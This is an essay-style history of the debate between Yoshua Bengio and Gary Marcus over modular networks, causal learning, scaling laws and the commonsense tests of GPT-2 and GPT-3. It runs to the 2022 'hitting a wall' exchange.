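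The 2017 paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to train the attention mechanism. A network trained only to make correct predictions would learn to attend to things that are trivially predictable. Bengio suggested that a learning agent's actual reward could eventually serve as the training objective instead, and advised researchers to start with toy problems.

### Modules that update only when needed

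*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), on which Bengio was a senior author, turned the second assumption into a working network. Two balls bouncing around a box affect each other only when they collide, so a model of the scene could mostly treat them separately. But in an ordinary recurrent network, every unit connects to every other. Training would have to set five-sixths of those connections to exactly zero to keep six independent processes apart.

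Goyal and colleagues therefore divided the network into modules, each with its own state and weights. At every time step the network goes through four stages:

1. Each module forms a query from its current state and compares it with the keys of the incoming data. One of the items on offer is a row of zeros that stands for "nothing relevant".
2. The network ranks the modules by how little attention they give to the row of zeros, and activates a fixed number of them, such as four out of six.
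3. The active modules read their chosen input and update their states, each with its own weights. The others keep their states unchanged, so they serve as memory.
4. The active modules use attention again, this time to read from all the modules, including the inactive ones.

The same weights can process any object whose key fits the query. Goyal and colleagues compared this to a programming function, which accepts any argument of the right type. They wrote that their modules work on "variables" in a similar sense, although a vector stands for both the variable's name and its content.

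Their simplest test was copying. A network reads a short sequence of characters, waits through a long run of blanks and then reproduces the sequence. The wait lasted 50 steps in training and 200 in the test. The modular network still had zero error, to two decimal places. A transformer's error rose from 0 to 0.54 and that of a standard recurrent network, the LSTM, to at least 3.56. In another test the networks read handwritten digits pixel by pixel. They trained on images 14 pixels wide and high, and the researchers then tested them on larger ones, with these percentages correct:

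| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, 4 of 6 active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Modular, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Modular, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM (600 units) | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The best modular network did much better than the others at 19 × 19. But the version with five active modules did worse than the transformer at every size, so the advantage depends on choosing the right number of active modules.

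The modular network also predicted the paths of bouncing balls better than the LSTM when the number of balls changed between training and test. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units hardly narrowed the gap. This comparison was the closest the paper came to testing whether a larger network would be enough, though 512 units is tiny by the standards of any later language model. In a small grid world, an agent with the modules was better at fetching an object when unfamiliar objects were nearby. Goyal and colleagues also replaced the LSTM in an Atari-playing agent with the modules, without changing any other setting, and reported much better performance across the full set of games.

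They said they were not trying to beat highly optimised systems. The results support their hypothesis that modular structure can help a small network generalise when the task has separable parts, but don't show how much that structure would matter for a large network with varied data.

### Finding which variable is the cause

Bengio's third assumption, that changes are local, offered a way to learn about causes. Marcus's experiment with even numbers had shown that two different functions can fit the training data equally well. The same is true of causes. If A and B vary together, a model in which A causes B and a model in which B causes A can describe the data equally well:

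P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B).

In general, no amount of data from a single unchanging source can show which of two variables causes the other. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing how quickly models of each causal direction adapt when the source changes, since the model with the right direction should adapt faster.

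Their example was rain and umbrellas. Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of days, that 90 per cent of people carry an open umbrella when it rains, and that 10 per cent do so when it is dry. Then the weather changes and it rains on half of all days. People's habits stay the same. A model that treats rain as the cause has to change one number, whereas the reversed model has to change all three of its numbers:

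| Model | Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain causes umbrellas | Rain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| | Umbrella, if rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Umbrella, if dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Umbrellas cause rain | Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| | Rain, if umbrella | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| | Rain, if no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The difference grows with the number of possible values. If A and B have ten values each, P(A) has nine free parameters, since the ten probabilities must add up to 1. P(B | A) needs nine for each of the ten values of A, which makes 90, so each model has 99 free parameters. If A is the cause and only P(A) changes, the correct model has to relearn only the nine parameters of P(A). In the reversed model, the change in P(A) affects P(B) and, through Bayes' rule, P(A | B), so all 99 may have to change. With N values each, the correct model relearns N − 1 parameters and the reversed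 model up to N² − 1. More parameters generally take more examples to learn, so the correct model should adapt sooner.

The advantage depends on what changes. If people's umbrella habits changed instead of the weather, only P(B | A) would be different. By the same count, the correct model would then have to relearn 90 parameters and the incorrect model 99. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit would be smaller in this case.

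To turn this into a training signal, they gave the learner a number γ and treated σ(γ), which lies between 0 and 1, as its belief that A causes B. In each episode both models adapt to a few examples from a changed distribution, and the learner adds up how well each one predicts them along the way. Let Δ be the log-likelihood of the A-causes-B model minus that of its rival. The gradient for γ is then

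σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ).

A learner that favors neither model has γ = 0 and a belief of 0.5. If Δ is 2, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.88 = −0.38, so gradient descent increases γ. The episodes should be short because the two models perform equally well with enough new data.

In simulations with ten values, repeated 10,000 times, the correct model did adapt faster, and its lead was greatest in the first 10 to 20 examples. The probability the learner assigned to the correct direction rose from 0.5 to about 1 within 500 episodes. In a harder test, A and B were hidden by mixing them, as a camera image mixes the positions of objects, and the learner unmixed them. But the mixing was a simple rotation, so the learner had to find only one angle. Bengio and colleagues described these as "very simple bivariate settings" and as a first step. A follow-up that Bengio presented in February 2020 recovered small causal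 graphs with more than two variables, again without telling the learner which variable had been disturbed.

Together, the papers are good evidence that each assumption can help a learner when the assumption is true. The researchers had designed most of the test worlds to make it true. It was still unknown whether the assumptions would help with photographs, conversations or scientific papers.

### The debate at Mila

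Bengio and Marcus debated on the evening of 23 December 2019 at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio directed, with Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI moderating. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, describes a two-hour event with a short presentation from each man, a discussion and audience questions. In the blogger gigasquid's summary a year later, *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), Bengio argued that deep learning could reach general AI through its own paradigm, while Marcus argued that it was insufficient alone and needed to be part of a hybrid that drew on symbols and other disciplines.

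Marcus and Bengio had both set reading for the audience, which Montreal.AI lists on its page for the debate, *The Best Way Forward For AI*. Marcus's list went back to 1998 and included his work on rule learning in infants and on what common kinds of network cannot learn. Bengio's list had nothing older than 2017 and consisted mainly of the proposals from his keynote.

Marcus published the full version of his case eight weeks later in *The Next Decade in AI*. One of his examples was a neural system for mathematics that could add up to six 1s correctly but failed at seven. He compared this to a computer language whose loops worked only for fewer than seven repetitions. He also argued that hybrids were already succeeding. Google Search combined language networks with a symbolic database of facts. Because Google ran Search on a huge scale and tested it constantly, he thought it would have dropped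 symbols if they were obsolete.

Bengio's main reply to such arguments was that the brain manages without a separate symbolic component. "Note that your brain is all neural networks", he had told the author Martin Ford in 2018, according to TechTalks. He thought researchers needed new architectures and training methods to achieve the goals of classical AI, such as reasoning and planning. Marcus had two answers. The first was that neurons might manipulate symbols in a way neuroscientists have yet to find, so brains being made of neurons is not evidence against symbols. The second was that even if brains had no such machinery, engineers could still use it, just as they use chips for exact arithmetic that no brain contains. The first answer is sound, but a brain that manipulates symbols with neurons alone would also show that a neural network can do it. The second is stronger because it does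 not depend on how brains work.

*A Smoldering Conflict Flares* calls the discussion "remarkably civil", and both Bengio and Marcus acknowledged that the two camps needed to collaborate. Both wanted machines that reason about causes and recombine familiar parts, and neither believed that scaling up existing networks would be enough. Marcus supported his own position by quoting the opening sentence of the meta-transfer paper, about how weak current methods are outside their training distribution.

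Bengio and Marcus also agreed that something has to be built in but disagreed about how much. In *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, Bengio (2020) accepted that every learner needs priors but preferred simple, general ones, arguing that evolution is more likely to produce them and that they are useful in more situations. Marcus thought Bengio's work on modules and causes was promising but that "stronger medicine" might be needed. He suspected that attempts to learn about causes would fail unless researchers also built in some constraints on how a system represents causal knowledge, and that doing so would probably lead them to hybrids.

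Smith counts hybrid systems as common ground and sees the differences as ones of terminology and history. That is hard to reconcile with the keynote, where Bengio had rejected the word "hybrid". He was willing to borrow abilities from symbolic AI, but that is different from connecting a network to a symbolic program, as OpenAI had done with its robot hand.

Between the keynote and the debate, Bengio presented an experiment that suggests neither side yet had a solution. *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019) described a set of tests called CLOSURE, in which systems answer questions about pictures of simple shapes. The systems had already been trained on questions that pick out an object by comparison ("the same size as the brown cube") and questions that ask whether two objects match. CLOSURE combined such familiar phrases in new ways.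 Networks that learned the whole task from examples did poorly on six of the seven tests. A hybrid, in which a network translates the question into a short program and ordinary code runs it, did poorly only on the three tests that involved logical words such as "and". The hybrid was better, as Marcus would have predicted, but running a program exactly doesn't help if the network has translated the question incorrectly.

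### What counts as deep learning

The argument continued in writing over the following ten days. On 26 December Marcus published a post-mortem subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio responded the same day. Marcus replied on 27 December under the title "A research program is not a set of techniques", and Bengio then published his own definition of deep learning. Marcus ended the exchange on 1 January 2020 with an essay on "science, engineering, research, and terminology". The technology site ZDNet covered the exchange under the headline "What's in a name?"

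The dispute over the word "pivot" was partly about what "deep learning" means. Calling Bengio's proposals a change of direction implied he had conceded that the old direction was wrong and that critics like Marcus had been right, while calling them the next stage of deep learning implied no concession. Dietterich had made the second kind of argument in January 2018, using a definition of deep learning broad enough to include any successful addition. If the term instead means the large, uniform networks of the 2010s, Bengio agreed with Marcus that they were not enough.

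Some of the disagreement between Bengio and Marcus would remain even if both gave up the term. They still disagree about whether to connect networks to existing symbolic programs, and so about where research money should go. They also have different expectations of how a successful system will work. In a written exchange that Marcus quotes, Bengio expected variants of deep learning to achieve "symbolic-like computation" by very different means from GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI", the classical symbolic approach). Such systems would learn, handle uncertainty and avoid the computation-heavy searches of the old programs. They would also share human limitations, such as managing "only few levels of recursion". Marcus expected any robust system to have some mechanism for binding variables to values and operating on those values.

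Bengio and Marcus could both be right, since a network could bind variables by Bengio's means and also fit Marcus's description. Their predictions come closest to conflicting over recursion. Most people lose track of "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", although its clauses are nested only two deep. A conventional program can keep nesting clauses until it runs out of memory. A system that reasoned well but broke down after a few levels would fit Bengio's picture better than a classical one. Neither man named a test or a date that would settle his prediction.

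Marcus said that researchers should judge a successful network by taking it apart and checking whether its components map onto variables, bindings, instances and operations, much as chemistry maps onto physics. He would count a perfect mapping as a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, and the absence of any mapping as a defeat for symbol manipulation. This test makes the disagreement empirical, which is an improvement on arguing about names. But it does not cover an approximate match, which is roughly what McCoy, Smolensky and their colleagues found when they examined language models in 2026.

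The same confusion over words explains two reports by Marcus that seem to contradict each other. He wrote in 2020 that Bengio had talked in the debate about techniques that pass variables by name, a standard device of symbol manipulation. He has also said that in 2019 Bengio denied that deliberate reasoning requires symbol manipulation. On one of his keynote slides, Bengio aimed to avoid the pitfalls of classical AI's "rule-based symbol-manipulation", but he also listed "manipulating variables, instances, references & indirection" among the things he wanted to keep. Bengio used "symbol manipulation" to mean the classical programme, with its hand-written rules and slow searches. Marcus uses it to mean operations on variables bound to instances, and the items Bengio wanted to keep make up most of that definition. Bengio therefore supported symbol manipulation as Marcus defines it, although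 he rejected the term.

The resemblance is only partial. In a language such as ALGOL 60, a procedure that receives a variable "by name" gets the expression itself and evaluates it each time it is used. Bengio's key is closer to a label attached to a value. Attention also usually blends values, so about 6 per cent of the result in the earlier example comes from the wrong items, whereas looking up a variable in a program should return its exact value. Training can push the attention weights close to 0 and 1, but nothing guarantees that they will stay there on unfamiliar inputs, where Marcus wanted a guarantee.

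### What became of the programme

Bengio repeated most of the keynote in February 2020 at a conference in New York. In November, he and Anirudh Goyal gathered the proposals into a long paper, *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which treats the sparse factor graph as one of several biases. If each factor links only a few variables, a reasoning system needs to make only those few agree at each step, and it can do so with a small number of specialised modules, which attention selects as they become relevant. Goyal and Bengio limited this sparsity assumption to knowledge about how the world works that people can put into words. In a later piece, introduced on DeepLearning.AI's page *Yoshua Bengio*, he hoped for networks that can reason and asked again whether the field already had the architectures it needed.

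The most convincing slow reasoning eventually came from reasoning models. These were large language models, built as ordinary transformers, that developers trained with reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before answering. They did not need the recurrent modules or the meta-transfer objective. Many large models do activate only some of their components for each token, but this technique, mixture of experts, predates Goyal and colleagues' modules and is meant mainly to save computing power.

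Bengio's description of the goal has held up better than his designs. He had characterised System 2 as slow, sequential and linguistic, and reasoning models work that way, generating one token after another. He had also expected reward to teach a system what to attend to. He seems to have overestimated how much new architecture this would take. The transformer was one of the baselines that his group's modules beat in the 2019 experiments. Nothing in those small tests suggested that, with far more data and a new kind of training, it would become the basis of the reasoning models.

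Bengio's work has since moved towards safety. On a Davos panel about alternatives to scaling, he presented "scientist AI", a way of training systems to make honest and reliable predictions (Digital Watch, *Next Phase of Intelligence*).

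## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the case for scale, 2020 to 2021

When Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal in December 2019, neither believed that larger networks would be enough. A month later, OpenAI researchers published measurements of how networks improve with size. Over the following year, the argument shifted from what engineers should build into a network to how much they could gain by enlarging it. It mostly concerned two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-3, announced in May 2020.

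### The scaling law

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that really did come next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly connection weights. Given plenty of data and training, the loss followed a power law:

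L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076.

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³.

Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only about 5 per cent. A tenfold increase reduces it by about 16 per cent (10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84), and a hundredfold increase by about 30 per cent. Halving the loss takes a model roughly 9,000 times larger.

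The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For models of those sizes, the formula gives losses of about 2.30 and 1.60. Since p = e^(−L), the typical probability assigned to the correct token rises from 10 to 20 per cent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different collection of text, so these are not its real scores, but they show roughly how much a hundredfold increase in parameters improves this measure.

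Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This counted against the hope of making progress through better design, which Bengio was pursuing with his modules. But the comparison was only between transformers of different proportions, so it doesn't rule out gains from a quite different design.

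Developers could also use the laws to decide how to divide additional computing power between model size and training data. With ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about five times larger and training it on only twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size. But a large model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens than a small one to reach the same loss. This advice led OpenAI to build GPT-3.

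The researchers tested a form of out-of-distribution generalisation. Models trained on web pages had a higher loss on books and Wikipedia, by a roughly constant amount, but this loss fell in step with the loss on web pages as the models grew. The result was encouraging, though moving from web pages to books is a mild change. Marcus's small networks had failed on a digit that never varied in training, and a failure of that kind would barely affect the average loss over ordinary English text.

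Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory of why their scaling laws held. They also knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, because natural language can't be predicted perfectly, and that their own equations would contradict each other at large enough scales. Avoiding overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones) would take about 3.5 times as much data for each tenfold increase in computing power, but their recipe for efficient training called for only about twice as much. They estimated that the contradiction would arise at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, a range that included GPT-3.

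The gap between loss and ability mattered more to the debate. The law predicts how well a model will guess the next token on average, but not whether it will be able to add, follow a story or plan a journey. Kaplan and colleagues left it to later work to test whether lower loss improved performance on such tasks. They suspected that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". A single token can decide whether an answer is right, yet it barely affects the average loss over billions of tokens.

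### Marcus's four steps

Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI*, published on 17 February 2020, set out the opposite programme. Its goal was "robust" AI that people could rely on to apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems, as they would expect of an ordinary adult. Marcus contrasted this with "pointillistic" intelligence, which handles many cases but fails unpredictably on others that look much the same.

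Marcus's four steps towards robust AI were a hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), reasoning, and cognitive models. By a cognitive model he meant an internal record of which things exist, their properties and how they relate to each other. He compared it to the record a video game keeps of a character's location, health and possessions. The game updates the record when the player does something, then uses it to determine what happens next. He thought people understand language in much the same way, updating a model of the situation with every sentence.

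He illustrated what happens without such a model by giving GPT-2 the beginnings of short texts to continue. Two of them came from a set of test questions that he was still developing and had presented at NeurIPS two months earlier:

- The narrator dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaners yesterday, has yet to pick them up, and asks where they are. GPT-2 continued, "at my mom's house."
- Six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen.

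GPT-2 gave the right kind of answer each time, a place or a number, but got the detail wrong. A program with a cognitive model would store the location of the clothes and change it only when somebody moved them. It would compute the number of frogs as 6 − 2 + 3 = 7. Marcus also asked what happens if you break a glass bottle of water, and one of GPT-2's continuations was that the water will probably roll.

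In an essay that January, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *My Bet* (2022), Marcus had described GPT-2 as a huge experiment on John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. He concluded that "so far it has failed", despite every advantage in data and computing power. He treated the same failures as evidence on both of the debate's questions, suggesting that something had to be built in and that more scale would not help.

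The paper's central claim was that systems which do not reason over detailed, structured internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". They would get some things right without understanding them, and would be unreliable when circumstances differed from the training data. The claim depends on what is inside the system, though many people read it as a forecast about large language models. If a later language model reliably keeps track of the laundry and frogs in Marcus's examples, either the claim is false or, as his wording allows, training has given the model the internal structure he said it needed.

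Marcus was confident that GPT-2 had no internal model because it behaved as if it had none. By the same reasoning, better behaviour in its successors would be some evidence that they have one, unless they succeed in another way, such as by recalling similar texts. To argue against scaling, Marcus needed to show that training on text could never produce such a model. He believed this, but GPT-2's mistakes could not establish it because they came from one model of one size.

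In March he debated Danny Lange, who led AI work at Unity, which makes software for building video games. GPT-3 appeared two months later and gave both sides better evidence.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 was 116 times larger than GPT-2 but worked in basically the same way. Many users were impressed that they could give it a new task in plain words or with a few examples, and it would often carry out the task without further training, though nobody had designed it to do this. Gwern (2020), in *GPT 3*, describes this as meta-learning, or learning to learn. The weights stay fixed while the model reads the prompt, but the numbers passing between the layers change with the text and in effect set the network up for the task.

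Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and independent researcher, spent much of June 2020 getting GPT-3 to write poems and parodies. He had needed to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth keeping, but only about five from GPT-3. These counts reflect one reader's taste, but they give a sense of the writing's quality that the model's loss does not. He conceded that GPT-3 still struggled with common sense and facts that people find effortless after childhood.

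Gwern took these results as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, which holds that abilities that seemed to need complicated designs will appear in simple networks once they are large and their training is varied enough. On this view, internet text contains so many different prediction problems that a small network can only pick up surface patterns, while a large enough one can learn the abstractions behind the text more easily than it can memorise the text. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had not run into the diminishing returns that many people expected. A power law always has diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues said of their own. Both statements can be true, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in scale but may also be more useful.

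Thoughtful sceptics disagreed with that last step. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* granted that the loss would keep falling as developers added computing power and data, but doubted that this would lead to general intelligence. It forecast that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it." This was reasonable given the evidence, since the scaling law did not guarantee otherwise, but the forecast about reasoning turned out to be wrong. The models that refuted it had also been trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning, so they don't show that a falling loss would have been enough by itself.

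### The tests of August 2020

Marcus and Davis assessed GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who had it, ran their prompts. The article printed six failures. In the best known, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained suit trousers decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

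Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, give the full results of 157 tests, built from about 80 different prompts. Nearly all the prompts were short stories for GPT-3 to continue, on subjects such as physical objects, time, space and psychology. Summers-Stay ran most prompts both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the token it rates most probable, and at his own preferred settings, which allowed some randomness. Marcus and Davis graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

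They warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on *AI Dungeon*, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly, without counting how many they dropped. GPT-3's 45 per cent success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how often it would have failed on ordinary questions.

The full list of tests is more informative than the article. Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 predicted death because phrases like "You are now dead" often follow similar stories, and that it drew no inferences about juice. Other tests support this explanation. When bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant replaced the grape juice, GPT-3's continuation at temperature 0 put the drinker in hospital. The model apparently gave more weight to the story's structure than to the drink's ingredients.

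For two of the six failures in Marcus and Davis's article, GPT-3 gave a reasonable answer to the same prompt under different settings. In one prompt, a dining table is wider than the doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had the host remove the door and cut it in half with a table saw, but at Summers-Stay's settings it had the host take the table apart. Another prompt was about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted as reasonable, but the article printed the other version, which digressed to the Cremation Association of North America. Marcus and Davis disclosed all of these results in the supplement, but readers of the article alone would have thought GPT-3 more consistently foolish than it was.

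Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was not a reliable interpreter of the world, which their evidence supports. They also made the much stronger claim that it had no idea what it was talking about, and the objection that followed was mainly to this claim.

### Rewording and resampling

Gwern replied that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model can fail because the prompt is badly written or has too few examples, or because the settings are wrong, and he reported often turning other people's failures into successes by changing these things. He compared this to an IQ test, which is easy to fail on purpose but hard to pass by accident. GPT-3 imitates text, including text by people who are joking or mistaken, so a silly continuation may be a reasonable prediction of how a silly story continues.

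Benchmarks, as well as anecdotes, suggested that GPT-3's performance depended on how it was prompted. OpenAI had reported a score below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but Gwern noted that better prompts could raise it above 70 per cent. GPT-3 also translated French into English worse with ten worked examples in OpenAI's original format than with no examples in a simpler format.

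Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection. They showed in their article that GPT-3 got the juice question right when they presented it as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one. But they said nobody could know in advance which wording would work.

One right choice out of two is also weak evidence of knowledge, because a coin flip would be right half the time. Gwern's standard was whether *any* prompt works, which becomes too easy to meet if the tester keeps trying. If each independent guess is right with probability g, at least one of k guesses is right with probability 1 − (1 − g)^k, which is 87.5 per cent for three guesses between two options. The argument from resampling is convincing only when the correct answer would be very unlikely by chance, or the successful wording also works on new questions.

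With that correction, both sides had a point, because they were measuring different things. Gwern wanted to know whether the knowledge was somewhere in the network. Marcus wanted AI that people could count on, and a system that needs the right wording from someone who already knows the answer is no use for that. GPT-3 probably contained a good deal of common sense but used it unreliably.

The distinction also affects what scale could be expected to fix. A network that lacks some piece of knowledge may need new machinery or much more data, but if it has the knowledge and produces it only when given the right prompt, further training might be enough to make it do so every time. OpenAI used this kind of further training to make later versions of GPT-3 follow instructions.

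### What happened to the prompts

By 2022 OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to the public, and Davis and Marcus could run their prompts themselves. In June, after Alexander had reported that a newer version got four of the six published failures right, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, tried 80 prompts on that version:

| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
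| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

They saw fewer bizarre answers and digressions, but only a slight improvement under strict grading. They also pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect progress but not deterioration. That is correct, but their own screening had a similar flaw. They had selected the prompts because a version of GPT-3 failed them in 2020, which would make almost any other version look a little better.

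A difference of five percentage points means little with so few tests. The grading was also not entirely consistent. In 2020 Marcus and Davis graded GPT-3's answer as a success even though it said that a twelve-inch box was too small for an eight-inch plate and then recommended packing material for the empty space. In 2022 they graded a sensible suggestion to protect the plate with packing material as flawed.

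The answers to individual prompts show how unevenly the models improved. The 2022 answer about the clothes comes from Alexander's test, and the other 2022 answers come from Davis and Marcus:

| Situation | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "at my mom's house" | "I have a lot of clothes" | at the dry cleaner's |
| Six frogs, two leave, three join | seventeen | seven | 5 |
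| Grape juice in cranberry juice | not tested | "You are now dead" | "not going to taste great" |
| Table wider than the doorway | not tested | saw the door in half, or take the table apart | turn the table sideways |

The frog problem is the most instructive case because GPT-3 solved it correctly in 2020 but not in 2022. Davis and Marcus observed that developers make sure a new model is better on average, but nothing in the training guarantees that it will still solve every problem the old one solved. A subroutine for adding and subtracting would not lose that ability in an update.

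The comparison was also not a clean test of scale. OpenAI had tuned the 2022 version to follow instructions, so its different answers could have come from the tuning. The change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is better evidence, since the main difference was size, and Marcus himself accepted that GPT-3 was an improvement.

Another difficulty was that the prompts were public. *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022) asked whether OpenAI had been correcting published failures one at a time. GPT-3 had earlier given various absurd explanations for a spurious correlation with Donald Trump's tweets, but now it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. This was suspicious but not conclusive, because a model that was more cautious in general would also answer that way. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts and found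 no sign that OpenAI had added the answers by hand. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that outsiders could not rule this out while the training data were secret.

He also argued that it didn't matter how a model handled particular strings of words, only whether the same kinds of failure kept appearing. This is a fair point about method, because a correct answer to the frog question is only one correct number for one set of inputs. To find out whether the model can do the sum, a tester would have to start with n frogs, have a leave and b join, and check that the answer is n − a + b each time, with new values for all three. That would test an operation over variables, which one published prompt cannot do, whether the model passes or fails.

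Once a language model reliably answers a kind of question in fresh wordings, however, critics can no longer say that such questions are beyond language models. Today's models easily answer questions about frogs, laundry and juice. Davis has kept testing new models, and the list in his *Reports on Informal Experiments* shows how much harder the questions have become. By July 2025 he was giving ChatGPT problems from high-school and introductory university mathematics. The 2020 tests were therefore good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but they did little to show what its successors could never do.

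### AI Debate 2

Montreal.AI held another event, AI Debate 2, on 23 December 2020. Marcus hosted the series of short talks and discussions, and the speakers included Sutton, the causality researcher Judea Pearl and Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman had doubts about how AI researchers were using his two systems. They usually held that deep learning had already provided System 1 and that System 2 still had to be added, a view Bengio's keynote had helped to spread.

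The GPT-3 tests give a good reason to share those doubts. Most of Marcus and Davis's prompts are questions for System 1. People can tell with hardly any effort whether grape juice is poisonous or whether a lawyer can wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-3 failed on questions like these, yet it could produce passable poems, which most people find slow and difficult to write. Language models in 2020 therefore still lacked much of System 1, and an added module for deliberate reasoning would have had to work from their unreliable common sense.

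## The "hitting a wall" exchanges of 2022

By early 2022 DeepMind and others had trained language models larger than GPT-3, and nobody knew how much more models would improve with size. On 10 March Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) in the magazine *Nautilus*. Many of the replies over the following months responded to the title, but the essay itself is more careful. It addresses both of the debate's questions, arguing that scale will not be enough and that the missing part is probably symbols.

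### The argument of the essay

Marcus begins with reliability. He thinks deep learning works best where rough results will do, because it recognises patterns. His phone found a picture of a rabbit that he had never labelled, because it resembled pictures that other people had labelled. The phone also sometimes confused his two children's baby photos, but that matters much less than a mistake by a self-driving car. A Tesla in "Full Self Driving Mode" approached a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. It recognised neither the person, whom the sign partly hid, nor the sign, which was not in its usual place at the roadside, and the driver had to take over. Another system labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was in front of the fruit. These are failures of out-of-distribution generalisation, the weakness Marcus had demonstrated with even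 numbers in the 1990s.

One remedy is to collect more data, so that fewer situations are unfamiliar, and OpenAI's scaling laws suggested that this would keep working. Marcus raises three objections:

- The laws track how well a model predicts the next word, and he denies that predicting words amounts to the deep comprehension AI needs.
- They are observed regularities and not laws of nature. Moore's law, a trend in chip production, held for decades and then arguably began to slow.
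- Some abilities were already lagging. DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3 showed scaling start to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper concluded that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

The point about comprehension is sound, and Kaplan and colleagues had already made a milder version of it. The comparison with Moore's law is also fair, though it gives no reason to expect a slowdown in any particular year. Only the lagging abilities are evidence that a limit was close. That evidence came from a few models over a narrow range of sizes, and an ability that lags in that range can still improve in larger models.

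Marcus then argues for symbols, and his main evidence is NetHack, a 1987 video game in which a player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and tries to find an amulet. At the end of 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1 in a NetHack competition that a team at Facebook helped to launch. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so memorised sequences of moves are useless. Marcus suspected that this was why the symbolic program won, because a player has to reason about objects and their relationships. His guess is plausible, but he had objected to Sutton that board games are closed tasks, and NetHack is a closed task too. Its rules stay the same in every dungeon, so a programmer can write down much of what a player needs to know.

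Spell-checking is a better example of why the two approaches should be combined. Older spell-checkers used rules about likely typos, such as swapping two letters. Peter Norvig pointed out that a company with Google's data could skip the rules and look at how users correct themselves. But Davis noticed that Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", although probably no user had ever typed that misspelling.

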